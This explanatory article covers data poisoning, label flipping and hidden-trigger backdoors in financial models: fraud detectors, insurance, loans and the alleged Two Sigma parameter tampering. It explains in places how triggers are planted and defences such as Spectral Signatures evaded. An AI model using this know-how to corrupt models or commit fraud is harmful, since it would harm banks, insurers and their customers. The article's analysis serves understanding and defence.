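Paladini and colleagues developed a defence that uses these differences. The bank first trains its detector as usual. It then randomly selects recent honest transfers, keeping their amounts and times but replacing details such as the receiving account and the internet connection. The altered transfers resemble those of a careful thief. The bank runs these simulated thefts through the detector, labels the ones the detector misses as fraud, and trains it again with them included. It repeats this process at every retraining.

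The method only works if the original data is clean. If a bank had unknowingly recorded months of thefts as honest transfers, it would be adding its simulated thefts to a dataset that already contained real thefts labeled as honest.

The table gives the average sums stolen before and after the bank adopts the defence.

| Detector | Thief with no knowledge | Thief with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
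| Random forest with autoencoder | €53,000 → €49,000 | €274,000 → €207,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 → €4,000 | €294,000 → €89,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 → €1,000 | €424,000 → €102,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 → €63,000 | €673,000 → €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 → €114,000 | €502,000 → €326,000 |
| SVM | €291,000 → €25,000 | €920,000 → €247,000 |

XGBoost did best and stopped the less informed thief almost completely. The SVM, which had lost the most, also improved greatly. A thief with full knowledge still went undetected because he tested every transfer on a copy of the improved detector, but he found fewer transfers that would pass, and none in one run against XGBoost.

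The defence hardly helped the random forest with the autoencoder. Against a conservative thief with no knowledge, losses rose by 32 per cent, from €46,622 to €61,491 (the paper's introduction mistakenly presents this figure as a reduction). With weekly retraining, the largest increase was 39 per cent. The choice of victims can produce increases of this size, so the defence may have been useless for this detector rather than harmful. One possible reason is that the defence consists of labelled examples, and an autoencoder doesn't learn from labels. Paladini and colleagues offer no explanation.

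For all the detectors, the defence was better at stopping the first theft from a customer than later ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the first successful theft has already poisoned the detector. But the change that theft makes to the customer's history would also make later thefts harder to stop, and the tests again cannot separate the two effects. The defence protected the money mostly by preventing ordinary evasion. A theft that the detector stops is labelled correctly, so it cannot mislead the next version.

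The defence also raised the number of false alarms by 13 to 83 per cent, depending on the detector. XGBoost without the defence wrongly flagged about 8,400 honest transfers in the two test months, so an increase in this range would add between 1,100 and 7,000. This may well be justified if the thief with no knowledge attacks, because the defence then saves a bank using XGBoost about €185,000. Without an attack, the bank annoys thousands of customers and gains nothing. Lunghi and colleagues warned in 2023 that banks could make this mistake if they overestimate the threat.

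The savings may also be somewhat overstated. Paladini and colleagues decided how many simulated thefts each detector needed by measuring its errors on thefts from their own earlier attacks, then tested the defence against the same kind of attack. A thief who adapted to the defence might do better, and they list this as a question for later research.

### Could outsiders do this to a real bank?

The Milan experiment doesn't necessarily refute the doubts that Lunghi and colleagues raised in 2023 about outside poisoners. Their claim is about changing the model, and although the simulated thief needed at most 203 transfers, the experiment doesn't establish that the model changed enough to matter. The thief may have succeeded through imitation, and Lunghi and colleagues may be right about poisoning.

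They also qualify the claim towards the end of the same paper, where they note that retraining can give the most recent data a disproportionate influence, which may make it easier to poison a detector with few transactions. The Milan detectors favoured recent data only mildly. A new transfer counted at most 2.7 times as much as one from six months earlier. Even with that weighting, 200 thefts among 475,767 transfers are a tiny share of what the detector learns from.

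A small fraction of all transfers can still be a large fraction of one kind, as with the late-evening phone purchases. The bank uses one detector for all its customers, and it judges each transfer largely by comparing it with the customer's own history. Thefts from 30 people could therefore affect how it judges everyone's transfers, provided that few honest transfers resemble the thefts. Neither group reports how many honest transfers do, although that number would do much to settle the dispute.

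The effect of the thefts also depends on how many transfers the detector is trained on. The Italian dataset averages about 3,000 transfers a day. Lunghi and colleagues have much busier systems in mind, where 200 thefts would be a far smaller fraction. A gang that wanted to poison a detector would do better to choose a small bank, or a large bank that trains separate models for small groups of customers.

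The later paper, *FRAUD-RLA*, objects to a different part of the Milan design, how much the thief can see. It describes a card thief who has a limited number of stolen cards and loses them as banks block them. He knows the card number but not the owner's buying habits, so he can't imitate them. Lunghi and colleagues point out that infecting a customer's device with malware is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, and that few criminals could do it often enough to threaten the whole payment system. They also cite earlier research in which most fraudsters' first purchase with a stolen card appeared unrelated to the owner's habits.

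Some card-fraud detectors also use data about the shop's terminal, such as how many frauds have recently occurred there. A thief normally can't see or control this data. The Milan detectors had no such features because they checked transfers between bank accounts.

The two groups also disagree about whether retraining helps the bank or the fraudster. In the 2025 threat model, a fraudster who has found a type of purchase that passes may find that it stops passing once the bank updates its detector. Both effects are plausible, and which one prevails should depend on how many of the thefts the bank has identified by the time it retrains. If customers complain quickly, the thefts enter the training data as frauds and the detector learns to recognise them, but if nobody complains, they enter as honest transfers. Investigators can also examine a payment after the detector has let it through, so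 a thief cannot be sure that a theft that passed will still count as legitimate when the bank retrains.

The objections in the 2025 paper are stronger for stolen cards than for hijacked bank accounts. Someone with malware on a victim's computer, or with her login details, can look through her past transfers. Carminati and colleagues needed only a month of them, an average of 18 per victim. It is harder for this thief to get a large dataset to train an imitation of the bank's detector. A gang could conceivably have both the account access and the dataset, but it would be far better equipped than the ordinary buyer of stolen card numbers.

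No group outside Milan appears to have repeated the experiment. The bank's data is private, so no one else can repeat it exactly. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a 2021–22 master's thesis by Ventura, describes the same use of the retraining process, but two of the researchers behind the Milan experiment supervised the thesis. *FRAUD-RLA* tests only evasion. The figures for the money stolen are therefore based on one bank's transfers, now more than ten years old, and on frauds that are mostly invented.

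Until somebody runs the missing comparison, the case for treating outside fraudsters as ordinary thieves who are good at imitation is stronger than the case for treating them as a poisoning threat. To create each false label, they also have to get a theft past the detector and hope that the customer doesn't notice, while an employee who can write the labels directly doesn't have to do either.

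## False labels and hidden triggers in financial models

Fraud investigators, labelling contractors and firms that supply finished models could try to get particular claims or loans approved. The supplier has the most control because it chooses the training data and the parameters.

A 2019 post published by the technology company O'Reilly described this possibility early. Its author pointed out that many employees, consultants and contractors have access to training data, with little oversight. One of them could alter labels until a model learned to award large loans or small insurance premiums to "people like themselves". Someone with access to the software that computes the scores could instead add a secret rule to its code, without changing the training data. In the post's example, the rule is triggered by an applicant aged 0 who has lived at the same address for 99 years. No real applicant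 fits that description, so the rule would do nothing until the insider or an associate submitted those values.

The author presented all this as brainstorming and gave no real case of either attack. Later experiments have tested parts of the idea.

### Random false labels in insurance claims

Label flipping means swapping the recorded answers, here "fraud" and "legitimate", without changing the rest of the data. According to Zeng and colleagues, flipping 5 per cent of the labels in a set of insurance claims reduced a model's recall, the share of actual frauds it flags, from 88 to 47 per cent.

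This figure is based on an experiment by Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. They trained a random forest on 1,000,000 claims of unstated origin, then retrained it after flipping labels. The table applies their recall and precision results to an insurer that receives 1,000 fraudulent claims among many honest ones.

| | Original labels | Flipped labels |
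|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 880 | 470 |
| Frauds missed | 120 | 530 |
| Honest claims flagged | about 230 | about 770 |

The second model misses 410 more frauds and raises more than three times as many false alarms. But the published figures can't all be right. Kure and colleagues report that the second model flagged 2.8 per cent of honest claims. If its 770 false alarms are 2.8 per cent of honest claims, there are about 27,500 honest claims for every 1,000 frauds. The model would make 1,300 mistakes in 28,500 claims, an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Kure and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 97.2 to 74.5 per cent, but an accuracy of 74.5 per cent would require nearly half of all claims to be fraudulent.

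The paper is also unclear about which labels were flipped, describing them once as 5 per cent of the fraud and non-fraud labels and once as 5 per cent of the fraud labels only. Its figures for the first model imply that roughly 20,000 of the million claims were fraudulent. If so, flipping 5 per cent of the fraud labels would change 1,000 labels and leave 19,000 frauds correctly marked, and it is hard to see why that would halve the recall. Flipping 5 per cent of both kinds would also mislabel 49,000 honest claims as fraud, making 72 per cent of all the fraud labels false. That could well ruin a model, but "5 per cent" would then be a misleading description of the change to the fraud examples.

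Their workflow also flips the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets. If the test set contained false labels too, even a perfect model would appear to catch only 19,000 of 68,000 "frauds", or 28 per cent. The fall from 88 to 47 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how much a real insurer would lose.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Flipping 5 to 20 per cent of the labels on pictures of digits and clothing never lowered a random forest's accuracy by more than 0.75 percentage points, though simpler linear models did much worse. The two results may be compatible. The ten classes of pictures are about equally common, so most labels in each class stay correct, whereas false examples can make up much of a rare class like fraud.

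Even if the insurance result is accurate, the attack would be of little use to a fraudster and makes more sense for someone who wants to damage the insurer. The fraudster's claim would still have a 47 per cent chance of being flagged, and every other fraudster would share the benefit. The insurer would have hundreds more honest customers complaining about investigations. Kure and colleagues call an accuracy of 74.5 per cent deceptive, but where 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, an insurer could be right 98 per cent of the time by paying every claim. It would very likely notice a model that did so much worse.

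### False labels for one kind of case

An attacker who chooses which labels to falsify can do more damage with fewer of them. In a 2022 experiment that Zeng and colleagues describe, researchers ran a profit test on a trading model's training examples and swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the 10 per cent that scored worst. The model's losses rose by more than 130 per cent. This is still sabotage, because the attacker doesn't receive the money the firm loses.

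A fraudster would falsify labels so that the model missed his own kind of claim. The clearest demonstration of this kind of attack comes from outside finance. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) used a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. Trucks made up about 3 per cent of the recordings. The researchers relabelled 48 truck recordings, about one in six, as cars. The retrained model then mistook 95.7 per cent of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

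If an attack affects only one class, accuracy can't fall by more than that class's share of the cases. If 2 per cent of an insurer's claims are fraudulent, its model could miss every fraud and lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. The insurer would notice the attack only if it separately measured recall, the share of frauds the model catches, and a narrower attack could escape that check too. If ten of every 1,000 frauds come from one garage and the model stops catching those ten, recall falls by at most one percentage point. An investigator who handles that garage's claims could enter the false labels as part of his ordinary work.

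*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats label flipping as a way to degrade a model generally and hidden triggers as a way to control particular outcomes. This is fair for random flips, but the truck experiment is an exception. The paper also covers a newer kind of model that uses a table of labelled examples each time it makes a prediction. Anyone who can edit that table can influence the next decision without waiting for retraining.

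### Two purchases that change the answer

False labels for one garage's claims help everyone who uses that garage, but a hidden trigger lets the attacker limit the benefit to people who know the pattern. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, tested hidden triggers on models that process a bank client's purchases in order. Each purchase is represented by a merchant category code, which records the type of shop.

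The basic attack takes 10 per cent of the clients in the training data, adds one or two rare codes to the end of each purchase history, and gives these clients the wrong label. The model learns to associate the codes with that label. To use the trigger, a client might buy something from a stamp dealer and then hire a boat, shortly before the bank runs the model. In one set of tests, one or two rare codes were enough, but common codes worked only in groups of four or five. For one type of network and one dataset, the codes had to come last in the history, so a later trip to the supermarket could stop the trigger from working.

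A more complex version has three output layers. One detects the trigger, one produces the normal output, and one produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. The table shows the results on three public datasets, none of which contains credit decisions.

| | Will the client leave the bank? | Which of two age groups? | Married? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,890 | 29,862 | 721,580 |
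| Accuracy of a clean model | 64.1% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Success of the attacker's output layer on triggered histories | 98.9% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Same answer as the clean model on untouched histories | 81.0% | 71.0% | 88.8% |
| Rank correlation with the clean model | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The attack succeeds much more often than the clean model because recognising two rare codes is much easier than predicting a client's age from purchases. The detecting layer was also right at least 98.8 per cent of the time, so it would miss few triggers.

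The last two rows measure concealment. Ermilova and colleagues imagine a bank that compares a new model with the one already in use and becomes suspicious if the answers change. They measure how often the two models give the same label and how similarly they rank clients, where a correlation of 1 means the same order. By these measures, the concealment is only moderate. The altered model labels about 11 to 29 per cent of clients differently from the clean one, which a careful bank would probably investigate. Two clean models trained separately might also differ often, since both are weak, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

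They hid another version much better by starting from the clean model and changing only the parameters that represent two rare codes. A client who never used those codes got exactly the same answer as before. The trigger was less reliable, working on 82 to 86 per cent of histories in the marital-status data but only 41 to 67 per cent in the data on departing clients. The clean models are already wrong about 36 to 45 per cent of those departing clients, so at the low end the trigger did almost nothing.

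An annotator could not carry out either version, because both require control over how the model is built. A supplier has that control, and a bank buying its first model has no clean model to compare it with.

### One false customer in an insurer's records

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, tested a less powerful attacker, who can only add records. Most of the researchers work for the German insurer Debeka, and they had in mind a broker or local branch whose customer records end up in the training data. If the model underestimates what some customers will cost, their premiums fall, and the broker sells more policies and earns a larger bonus.

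The first dataset had 13,904 health-insurance customers, and the models predicted how much each would claim. Kühlem and colleagues tested a neural network and a set of decision trees. They invented a 20-year-old accountant in York who smoked and had heart disease and diabetes, and recorded a claim of only 12,645 for her in a dataset where claims ran up to 63,770. The trigger was the combination of York, heart disease and accountancy.

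After the researchers added this one record to a training set of 11,123, both models roughly halved their prediction for the same woman. The models might only have memorised her record, so the researchers also tested 20 other invented customers who shared the trigger but differed in most other respects. The median prediction for these customers also dropped quickly, though by less. Two other triggers worked about as well, and the models' average error on ordinary customers did not noticeably change.

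One record can do this because the combination is rare. The data covers 91 cities and dozens of jobs, so there are few if any genuine records to contradict the false one. Rarity also limits the profit, because the broker needs real customers who match the trigger, and someone who lies about her city or illness to match it may find her policy void. Kühlem and colleagues conclude that an attacker would probably have to plant several triggers to gain much.

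The same method largely failed on fraud detection. The second dataset had 15,420 car-insurance claims, 6 per cent of them fraudulent, with 12,335 in the training set. The researchers added invented claims labelled as legitimate and checked whether similar claims would then pass. In most cases, even the claim they had copied passed only after they added at least 200 identical copies. The best trigger included a spelling of a car make that occurred only three times in the training data. With this trigger, the neural network passed the copied claim after 40 copies, but it did not reliably pass other claims containing the trigger until more than 200 had been added. When the added claims varied, as they would need to in order to look genuine, the decision trees never learned the trigger, even from 1,000 claims.

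The fraud models were also tuned to flag claims readily. The decision trees flagged 727 of the 1,542 claims in the test set, including 88 of the 92 frauds. The researchers weighted each fraud 16 times as heavily as an honest claim when training the neural network. Kühlem and colleagues think the attack may have failed because the added "honest" examples had to outweigh this. If they are right, a setting that causes many false alarms also gives the insurer some protection against triggers.

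Model size may also matter. The health network had 52,291 adjustable parameters and the fraud network only 701, so the health network had far more room to memorise an odd record. The researchers tested this by changing the models' complexity. Simpler decision trees resisted the health attack better, and much more complex trees were far easier to attack in the fraud test. Shrinking the health network, however, made no clear difference.

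### Triggers in loan applications

Attacks have succeeded much more often in experiments on loan data. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, give the example of a borrower who wants a model to predict that he will repay. They tested five types of model on several datasets, including one of loans. On the loan data, the clean models were right 66 or 67 per cent of the time. Their attacker can change training records but doesn't know which model the lender uses.

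In the simplest test, the trigger was a single value 10 per cent beyond the normal range. If recorded incomes ran from 0 to 200,000, the attacker would enter 220,000. Altering at most 3 per cent of the training records made the models give the attacker's chosen answer in nearly every case with the trigger, for all but one combination of model and dataset. Accuracy on ordinary cases hardly changed.

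An impossible or extreme value is easy to spot, so Pleiter and colleagues also built a trigger from the most common values of the three most important features. Each value looks ordinary, but no clean record had all three. This trigger also worked almost every time in most tests, again with no more than 3 per cent of the records altered.

These attacks probably worked because the attackers had more freedom than in the car-insurance fraud study, where the attack failed even though 1,000 added claims made up 8 per cent of the training set. Pleiter and colleagues could set the three features to any values they liked, and they picked common ones to make the trigger harder to notice, even though extreme values worked better. Kühlem and colleagues tried to use details that a claimant could plausibly have. A lender probably verifies the three features that matter most to it, and a borrower can't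 easily arrange to have the right values for all of them.

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, extended the attack to categorical features, such as job or type of housing. They converted each category into a number based on how common it is, then calculated one set of shifts to apply across the whole record. The attack reached success rates of up to 100 per cent, and it also worked on a model trained with Google's commercial service Vertex AI. But a real borrower would find it even harder to produce a trigger that can shift any entry in an application. The attack is more plausible if an accomplice can edit the borrower's file before the model scores it, though that accomplice could often give the borrower a good credit history instead.

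Lenders can't rely on detecting the trigger either. Pleiter and colleagues had the most success with a defence called Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual training examples by examining the numbers a model computes internally. An attacker who adapted to it still evaded it in most cases. When Tajalli and colleagues tested the same defence under the conditions least favourable to their attack, it missed the attack more than 78 per cent of the time.

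### Who would choose which attack

| Attack | Access needed | Effect on overall accuracy | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random false labels | Permission to edit a large number of labels | Potentially large | All fraudsters a little, and nobody in particular |
| False labels for one kind of case | Permission to edit the labels of those cases, perhaps a few dozen | At most the share of those cases | Everyone with such a case, including strangers |
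| Hidden trigger in the training data | Ability to add or change records | Negligible in the insurance and loan tests | People who know the trigger and can produce it |
| Hidden rule in the model or scoring software | Control of training or of the code | None for cases without the trigger | The same people |

A fraudster has good reason to avoid random flips, and his choice among the other attacks depends on his job. A claims handler who can approve payments doesn't need to corrupt a model to pass one false claim. He would consider it only for a long series of claims, or if colleagues reviewed his approvals but not his labels. A labelling contractor can't approve payments, so false labels may be his only means of fraud. A supplier can build a trigger into a model and sell the trigger to borrowers long after delivery, provided the lender doesn't retrain the model on clean data.

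The O'Reilly post suggests that a firm should run its model on its own employees, consultants and contractors and look for suspiciously good scores. The check takes little effort and would catch an insider who favoured himself, but not one who sold favourable treatment to outsiders, as the TransUnion employee allegedly did for some 80 consumers.

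## The Two Sigma trading models altered by an employee

An insider whose pay depends on a model's performance can profit from corrupting it without getting any loan or claim approved. American authorities accuse Jian Wu, a former researcher at the New York firm Two Sigma, of altering trading models to increase his pay. Two Sigma runs hedge funds, which invest pooled money for wealthy clients and institutions, and managed about $60 billion in 2023. Its computer models forecast prices and determine its trades. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023), a Wall Street Journal report, describes these models as thousands of lines of Java code.

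Wu allegedly changed the models' parameters, not their training data, so the case is not data poisoning. It is still the most detailed public account of an employee accused of corrupting a financial model to get higher pay.

Most of what is known about the firm's failings comes from an order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued in January 2025. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. Wu was not a party to the settlement. The claims about his conduct come from an SEC complaint and a criminal indictment, both announced on 11 September 2025, and they remain allegations. Wu has denied responsibility, but his fullest reply dates from December 2023, before either set of charges.

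### What a decorrelation parameter does

A trading firm gains little from a new model that makes the same forecasts as its existing ones. The Two Sigma employee changed decorrelation parameters, which control how much of the existing models' forecasts a new model removes from its own.

An invented example with one existing model shows the principle. The new model makes a raw forecast of how much a stock's price will change, then subtracts the existing model's forecast multiplied by the decorrelation parameter, *d*:

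output = raw forecast − *d* × existing forecast

| | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model's forecast | +2.0% | −1.0% |
| New model's raw forecast | +2.3% | −0.8% |
| New model's output if *d* = 1 | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| New model's output if *d* = 0 | +2.3% | −0.8% |
| Both models' outputs added, *d* = 1 | +2.3% | −0.8% |
| Both models' outputs added, *d* = 0 | +4.3% | −1.8% |

The new model's forecasts for both stocks are slightly higher than the existing ones. This difference is the only new information the model adds. When *d* is 1, the model outputs only this difference. When *d* is 0, it subtracts nothing, so its output mostly repeats the existing forecast.

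Suppose the firm invests $1 million in a stock for each percentage point it is forecast to rise, and bets $1 million against it for each point it is forecast to fall. When *d* is 1, the firm buys $2.3 million of stock A and bets $0.8 million against stock B. When *d* is 0, it counts the existing forecast twice, so it buys $4.3 million of A and bets $1.8 million against B.

The parameter also changes how good the new model looks. If A rises by 2 per cent and B falls by 1 per cent, the existing model's trades earn $50,000, and the new model's trades earn $4,000 with *d* at 1 or $54,000 with *d* at 0. A manager who saw only the $54,000 would think the new model slightly better than the old one, although $50,000 of it comes from repeating the old model's forecasts. If both prices moved by the same amounts in the opposite direction, the firm would lose $104,000 in total with *d* at 0, compared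 with $54,000 with *d* at 1.

Repetition becomes more dangerous as the number of models grows. Suppose the monthly profits of two models each have a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely results vary) of $10 million. The standard deviation of their combined profit, in millions, is

√(10² + 10² + 2 × *ρ* × 10 × 10)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two. If their profits are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and the result is about $14 million. If they always rise and fall together, *ρ* is 1 and the result is $20 million. For 14 such models, the figures are about $37 million and $140 million. The average profit is the same either way, so a firm that believes it has 14 independent models when it really has 14 copies is taking nearly four times the risk it thinks it is.

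### The open database and the unreviewed tickets

According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma kept its models' code in protected files. Some parameters were too large for those files, so the firm stored them in a separate database that many employees could edit. The invented example needs only one number, but a model that has to differ from many others could need many. The models' forecasts depended on the database as much as on the code, but the database was much less protected.

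Employees began warning about this problem in March 2019. The firm took four years to address it, according to ThinkAdvisor, a trade publication that carried a Bloomberg report on the charges. The firm had 32 months after the first warning to close the database before the alleged tampering began in November 2021.

In May 2022, someone accidentally overwrote parameters in the database. Two Sigma responded by routing changes through logged requests, but nobody reviewed how those changes would affect a model.

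A ticket system of this kind can prevent accidents but can miss deliberate tampering. For example, a researcher might ask to refresh one model's parameters and attach a file of 5,000 numbers. A colleague checks that the file belongs to that model before loading it, which makes it much less likely that another model's parameters will be lost by mistake. But if the researcher has set the decorrelation parameter to zero, the colleague loads that too, because the request is complete and the file works.

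A ticket system can make a harmful change look more legitimate. It records that one person asked for the change and another made it, which a manager could easily mistake for approval. Two Sigma used tickets for about 15 of the 21 months in which Wu allegedly altered models.

### What the authorities allege

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a summary of its complaint, alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models that he had created or helped to create. He allegedly told Two Sigma that the models were producing unique forecasts when his changes had made them effectively copy other models' forecasts. As a result, Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. The invented firm similarly bought $4.3 million of stock A instead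 of $2.3 million.

In the criminal case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu changed the parameters only after the firm had approved the models and released them for use. It also alleges that he secretly tested models on datasets that misrepresented how they would perform after release. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

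Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, says the purpose was to create a false impression of unique "alpha", the industry's term for returns beyond those an investor could get by simply following the market. Copying a successful model was a sensible way to do this because its forecasts had already proved profitable, whereas a forecast invented from nothing would be profitable only by luck.

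These allegations are about deception as well as unauthorised changes. If Wu openly switched off decorrelation because he thought the models would do better without it, he might have broken a rule, but he would not have misled anyone about how the models worked. The claims about test data and concealment are therefore important to the prosecution, and no jury has considered either.

### How the changes came to light

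The SEC's order says that Two Sigma found the changes after it began monitoring the database. Zuckerman and Chung instead report that the discovery began in the summer of 2023, when senior executives noticed that some models' results were more closely correlated than expected, which led to Wu. Both accounts could be true, because a rise in correlation shows that some models have become too similar, and a record of edits shows which parameters changed and who changed them.

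Two Sigma depends on independent forecasts, so it is surprising that the correlations did not raise suspicion earlier. The changes may have been small at first. Zuckerman and Chung wrote in October 2023 that Wu made them in two stages over the previous year, but the SEC later dated the first to November 2021. If most of the effect came from the later changes, the executives had less time to notice it.

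A third and much weaker explanation is that Wu's own recklessness caused his downfall. *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025), an article in the Manhattan local paper West Side Spirit, suggests this by citing an anonymous post of January 2023 on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, in which someone boasted of earning $23.5 million in 2022. The sum is close to Wu's reported pay, and the firm suspended him seven months after the post, but the article gives no evidence that he wrote it or that it prompted an investigation.

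### Who gained and who lost

Two Sigma told clients in October 2023 that the changes had produced $450 million in gains for some funds and $170 million in losses for others. The SEC's order gives slightly lower figures, over $400 million and about $165 million.

Both sets of figures compare what the funds earned with what they would have earned if nobody had altered the models. A fund with a "loss" might therefore have made money, but less than it would have otherwise. The figures are estimates, because someone had to calculate how the unaltered models would have traded.

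Clients bore most of the shortfall, and Two Sigma repaid them. The funds that gained included those in which the firm's executives and employees invest, but Zuckerman and Chung report that funds open to clients also gained. The published allegations do not include a claim that Wu chose which funds would benefit, so there is little basis for concluding that he took money from clients to give it to colleagues.

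The firm agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. With the repayments, the affair cost it about $255 million, not counting legal fees or clients who left.

By the firm's figures, the gains exceeded the losses by about $280 million. In *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator* (2023), a column in his Money Stuff newsletter, Matt Levine jokes that a researcher who earns clients that much extra might reasonably expect a larger bonus. The firm could keep the change in the funds it helped and undo it in the rest.

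Levine thinks the change probably did not improve performance reliably, but raised profits for a while by taking more risk. In the invented example, doubling the bets increases both the gains when the existing model is right and the losses when it is wrong. He adds that higher returns can be an early sign of trouble for a firm that sells uncorrelated returns. Levine inferred this from press reports, without access to the models, but his explanation fits the SEC's later description of copied forecasts better than the idea that Wu had discovered a real improvement.

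### Wu's reply

In December 2023 Wu asked a New York court to make Two Sigma name the people who had spoken to investors and journalists about him, so that he could bring defamation claims. In his petition, as summarised in Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*, he said that any loss resulted from the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. Two Sigma called the defamation claim frivolous.

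According to the petition, researchers monitored their models after release and often changed them to fix technical problems, update data or make them more efficient. No formal policy required approval, and researchers commonly made changes without it. The SEC's later findings support much of this. Two Sigma's controls were weak, since it took four years to deal with a database open to many employees and, in the meantime, handled changes through tickets that nobody reviewed.

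It is less clear whether Wu broke a rule. Two Sigma told clients that he had violated internal procedures, but Zuckerman and Chung could not establish whether the firm had a policy against calibrating models (adjusting their parameters) without authorisation. They quote a person close to the situation who said that Wu had calibrated the models but not altered them, and they note that people can see calibration as more routine than altering a model.

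This distinction does not help much with a decorrelation parameter. In the invented example, changing *d* from 1 to 0 alters no code but raises the new model's forecast for stock A from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. Aaron Brown, an experienced quantitative trader with no knowledge of the case, told the Wall Street Journal that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

Wu also said that a separate portfolio and trading group, not he, decided whether to use his models and how much weight to give them. This is a reasonable point about responsibility for the losses, but a weaker answer to the charge of deception, because the group could choose sensible weights only if it knew what the models did. If the invented firm had known that its two forecasts were nearly the same, it could have halved the weight of each and traded on forecasts of +2.15 and −0.9 per cent, close to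 the +2.3 and −0.8 it intended.

Wu's reply does not address the most serious allegations, partly because he wrote it almost two years before prosecutors published them. Lax approval of routine updates would not explain misleading test data or attempts to hide earlier changes. Patrick Smith, a lawyer who had represented Wu in the civil matter, did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the charges.

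Wu blamed the missing policy on a feud between Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*, a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished in 2026, offers some support for this. Overdeck oversaw the researchers who designed the models, and Siegel oversaw the engineers who built the systems that ran them. The founders had to agree on most decisions, and their teams quarrelled over bonuses and recruitment. Each team could easily have left the database to the other, because it stored the researchers' parameters on the engineers' systems.

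The feud may have prolonged the delay, but it is a less convincing explanation for the firm's failure to act in 2019. The relationship deteriorated further during the pandemic, which began a year after the first warnings about the database, and only reached a crisis in 2023.

### The state of the cases in 2026

Wu faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and each count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the indictment. As of early October 2026, there was no public report of his arrest, or of a ruling on the merits or a judgment in the criminal or the civil case.

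An American criminal trial generally cannot begin without the defendant, but the SEC's civil case can end in a default judgment if he never responds. The SEC is asking for repayment of his gains with interest, a penalty and a ban on working with investment advisers. A default judgment would come without a trial of the evidence, so it would do little to establish whether his account or the SEC's is right.

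Prosecutors say that Wu used part of his pay to buy a multimillion-dollar apartment in Manhattan, and according to West Side Spirit he could have to forfeit it in the criminal case. The paper also reports that his petition against Two Sigma was closed in 2024 but does not explain how. The petition sought only the names of people to accuse of defamation, so its closure does not show whether the firm's statements about him were true.

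Two Sigma's leadership dispute has also continued. In August 2026 Siegel's representative on the management committee went to arbitration to have himself declared joint chief executive. Some large clients have left, but the firm manages about $85 billion, more than when the affair became public.

### Why he would want the models to keep working

Wu said in his petition that he was paid $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022. He gave the figures to show how much the firm's statements had cost him. Prosecutors consider the 2022 pay the proceeds of fraud. They call all of it "inflated" and don't estimate what he would have earned honestly. If he had earned the same in 2022 as in 2020, the inflated part would be about $19 million.

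A rise of that size shows how much a researcher could gain by making a model look better, but it doesn't prove tampering, since hedge funds sometimes pay very large bonuses for real discoveries. People familiar with the situation told Zuckerman and Chung that the employee wanted the firm to get better results, which could also have earned him more money and helped him advance. Money Stuff points out that everyone at such a firm is trying to do the same.

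The incentive becomes dangerous when an employee can make his work measure better without improving it. Suppose the invented firm pays a researcher 5 per cent of any profit from his model's trades. When the forecasts are right, he receives $200 with *d* at 1 and $2,700 with *d* at 0. When they are wrong, he receives nothing in either case, but the firm's clients lose more with *d* at 0. Two Sigma's bonus formula is not public and was no doubt more complicated, but any scheme that pays for a model's apparent contribution gives researchers some reason to exaggerate it.

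Levine compares the affair to the familiar story of a rogue trader who takes forbidden risks to get a bigger bonus, makes money for a while and then loses more than he made. Two Sigma trades only on its computers' instructions, so an employee there would have found it hard to do this by placing his own trades. He would have had to change the models that produce the instructions.

An employee in this position needs the model to work at least until the firm has calculated his bonus, and preferably for years. A crash would end the payments and probably start an investigation. The insurance broker whom Kühlem and colleagues imagined has the same interest in keeping the corrupted model in use.

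A researcher who inflates his model's results also needs no accomplice, because his own employer pays him the money as salary. The credit-bureau employees sold their access to outsiders, so there were bribes to trace and borrowers to question. The researcher's profits can be real, and he only has to claim falsely that his model found them.

### How someone could do the same with training data

The alleged parameter changes are model poisoning in NIST's terms, not data poisoning. The allegation about test data doesn't describe data poisoning either, because people use test data to see how a model performs, and the model doesn't learn from it. But an employee with the same motive could get much the same result by changing a model's training data.

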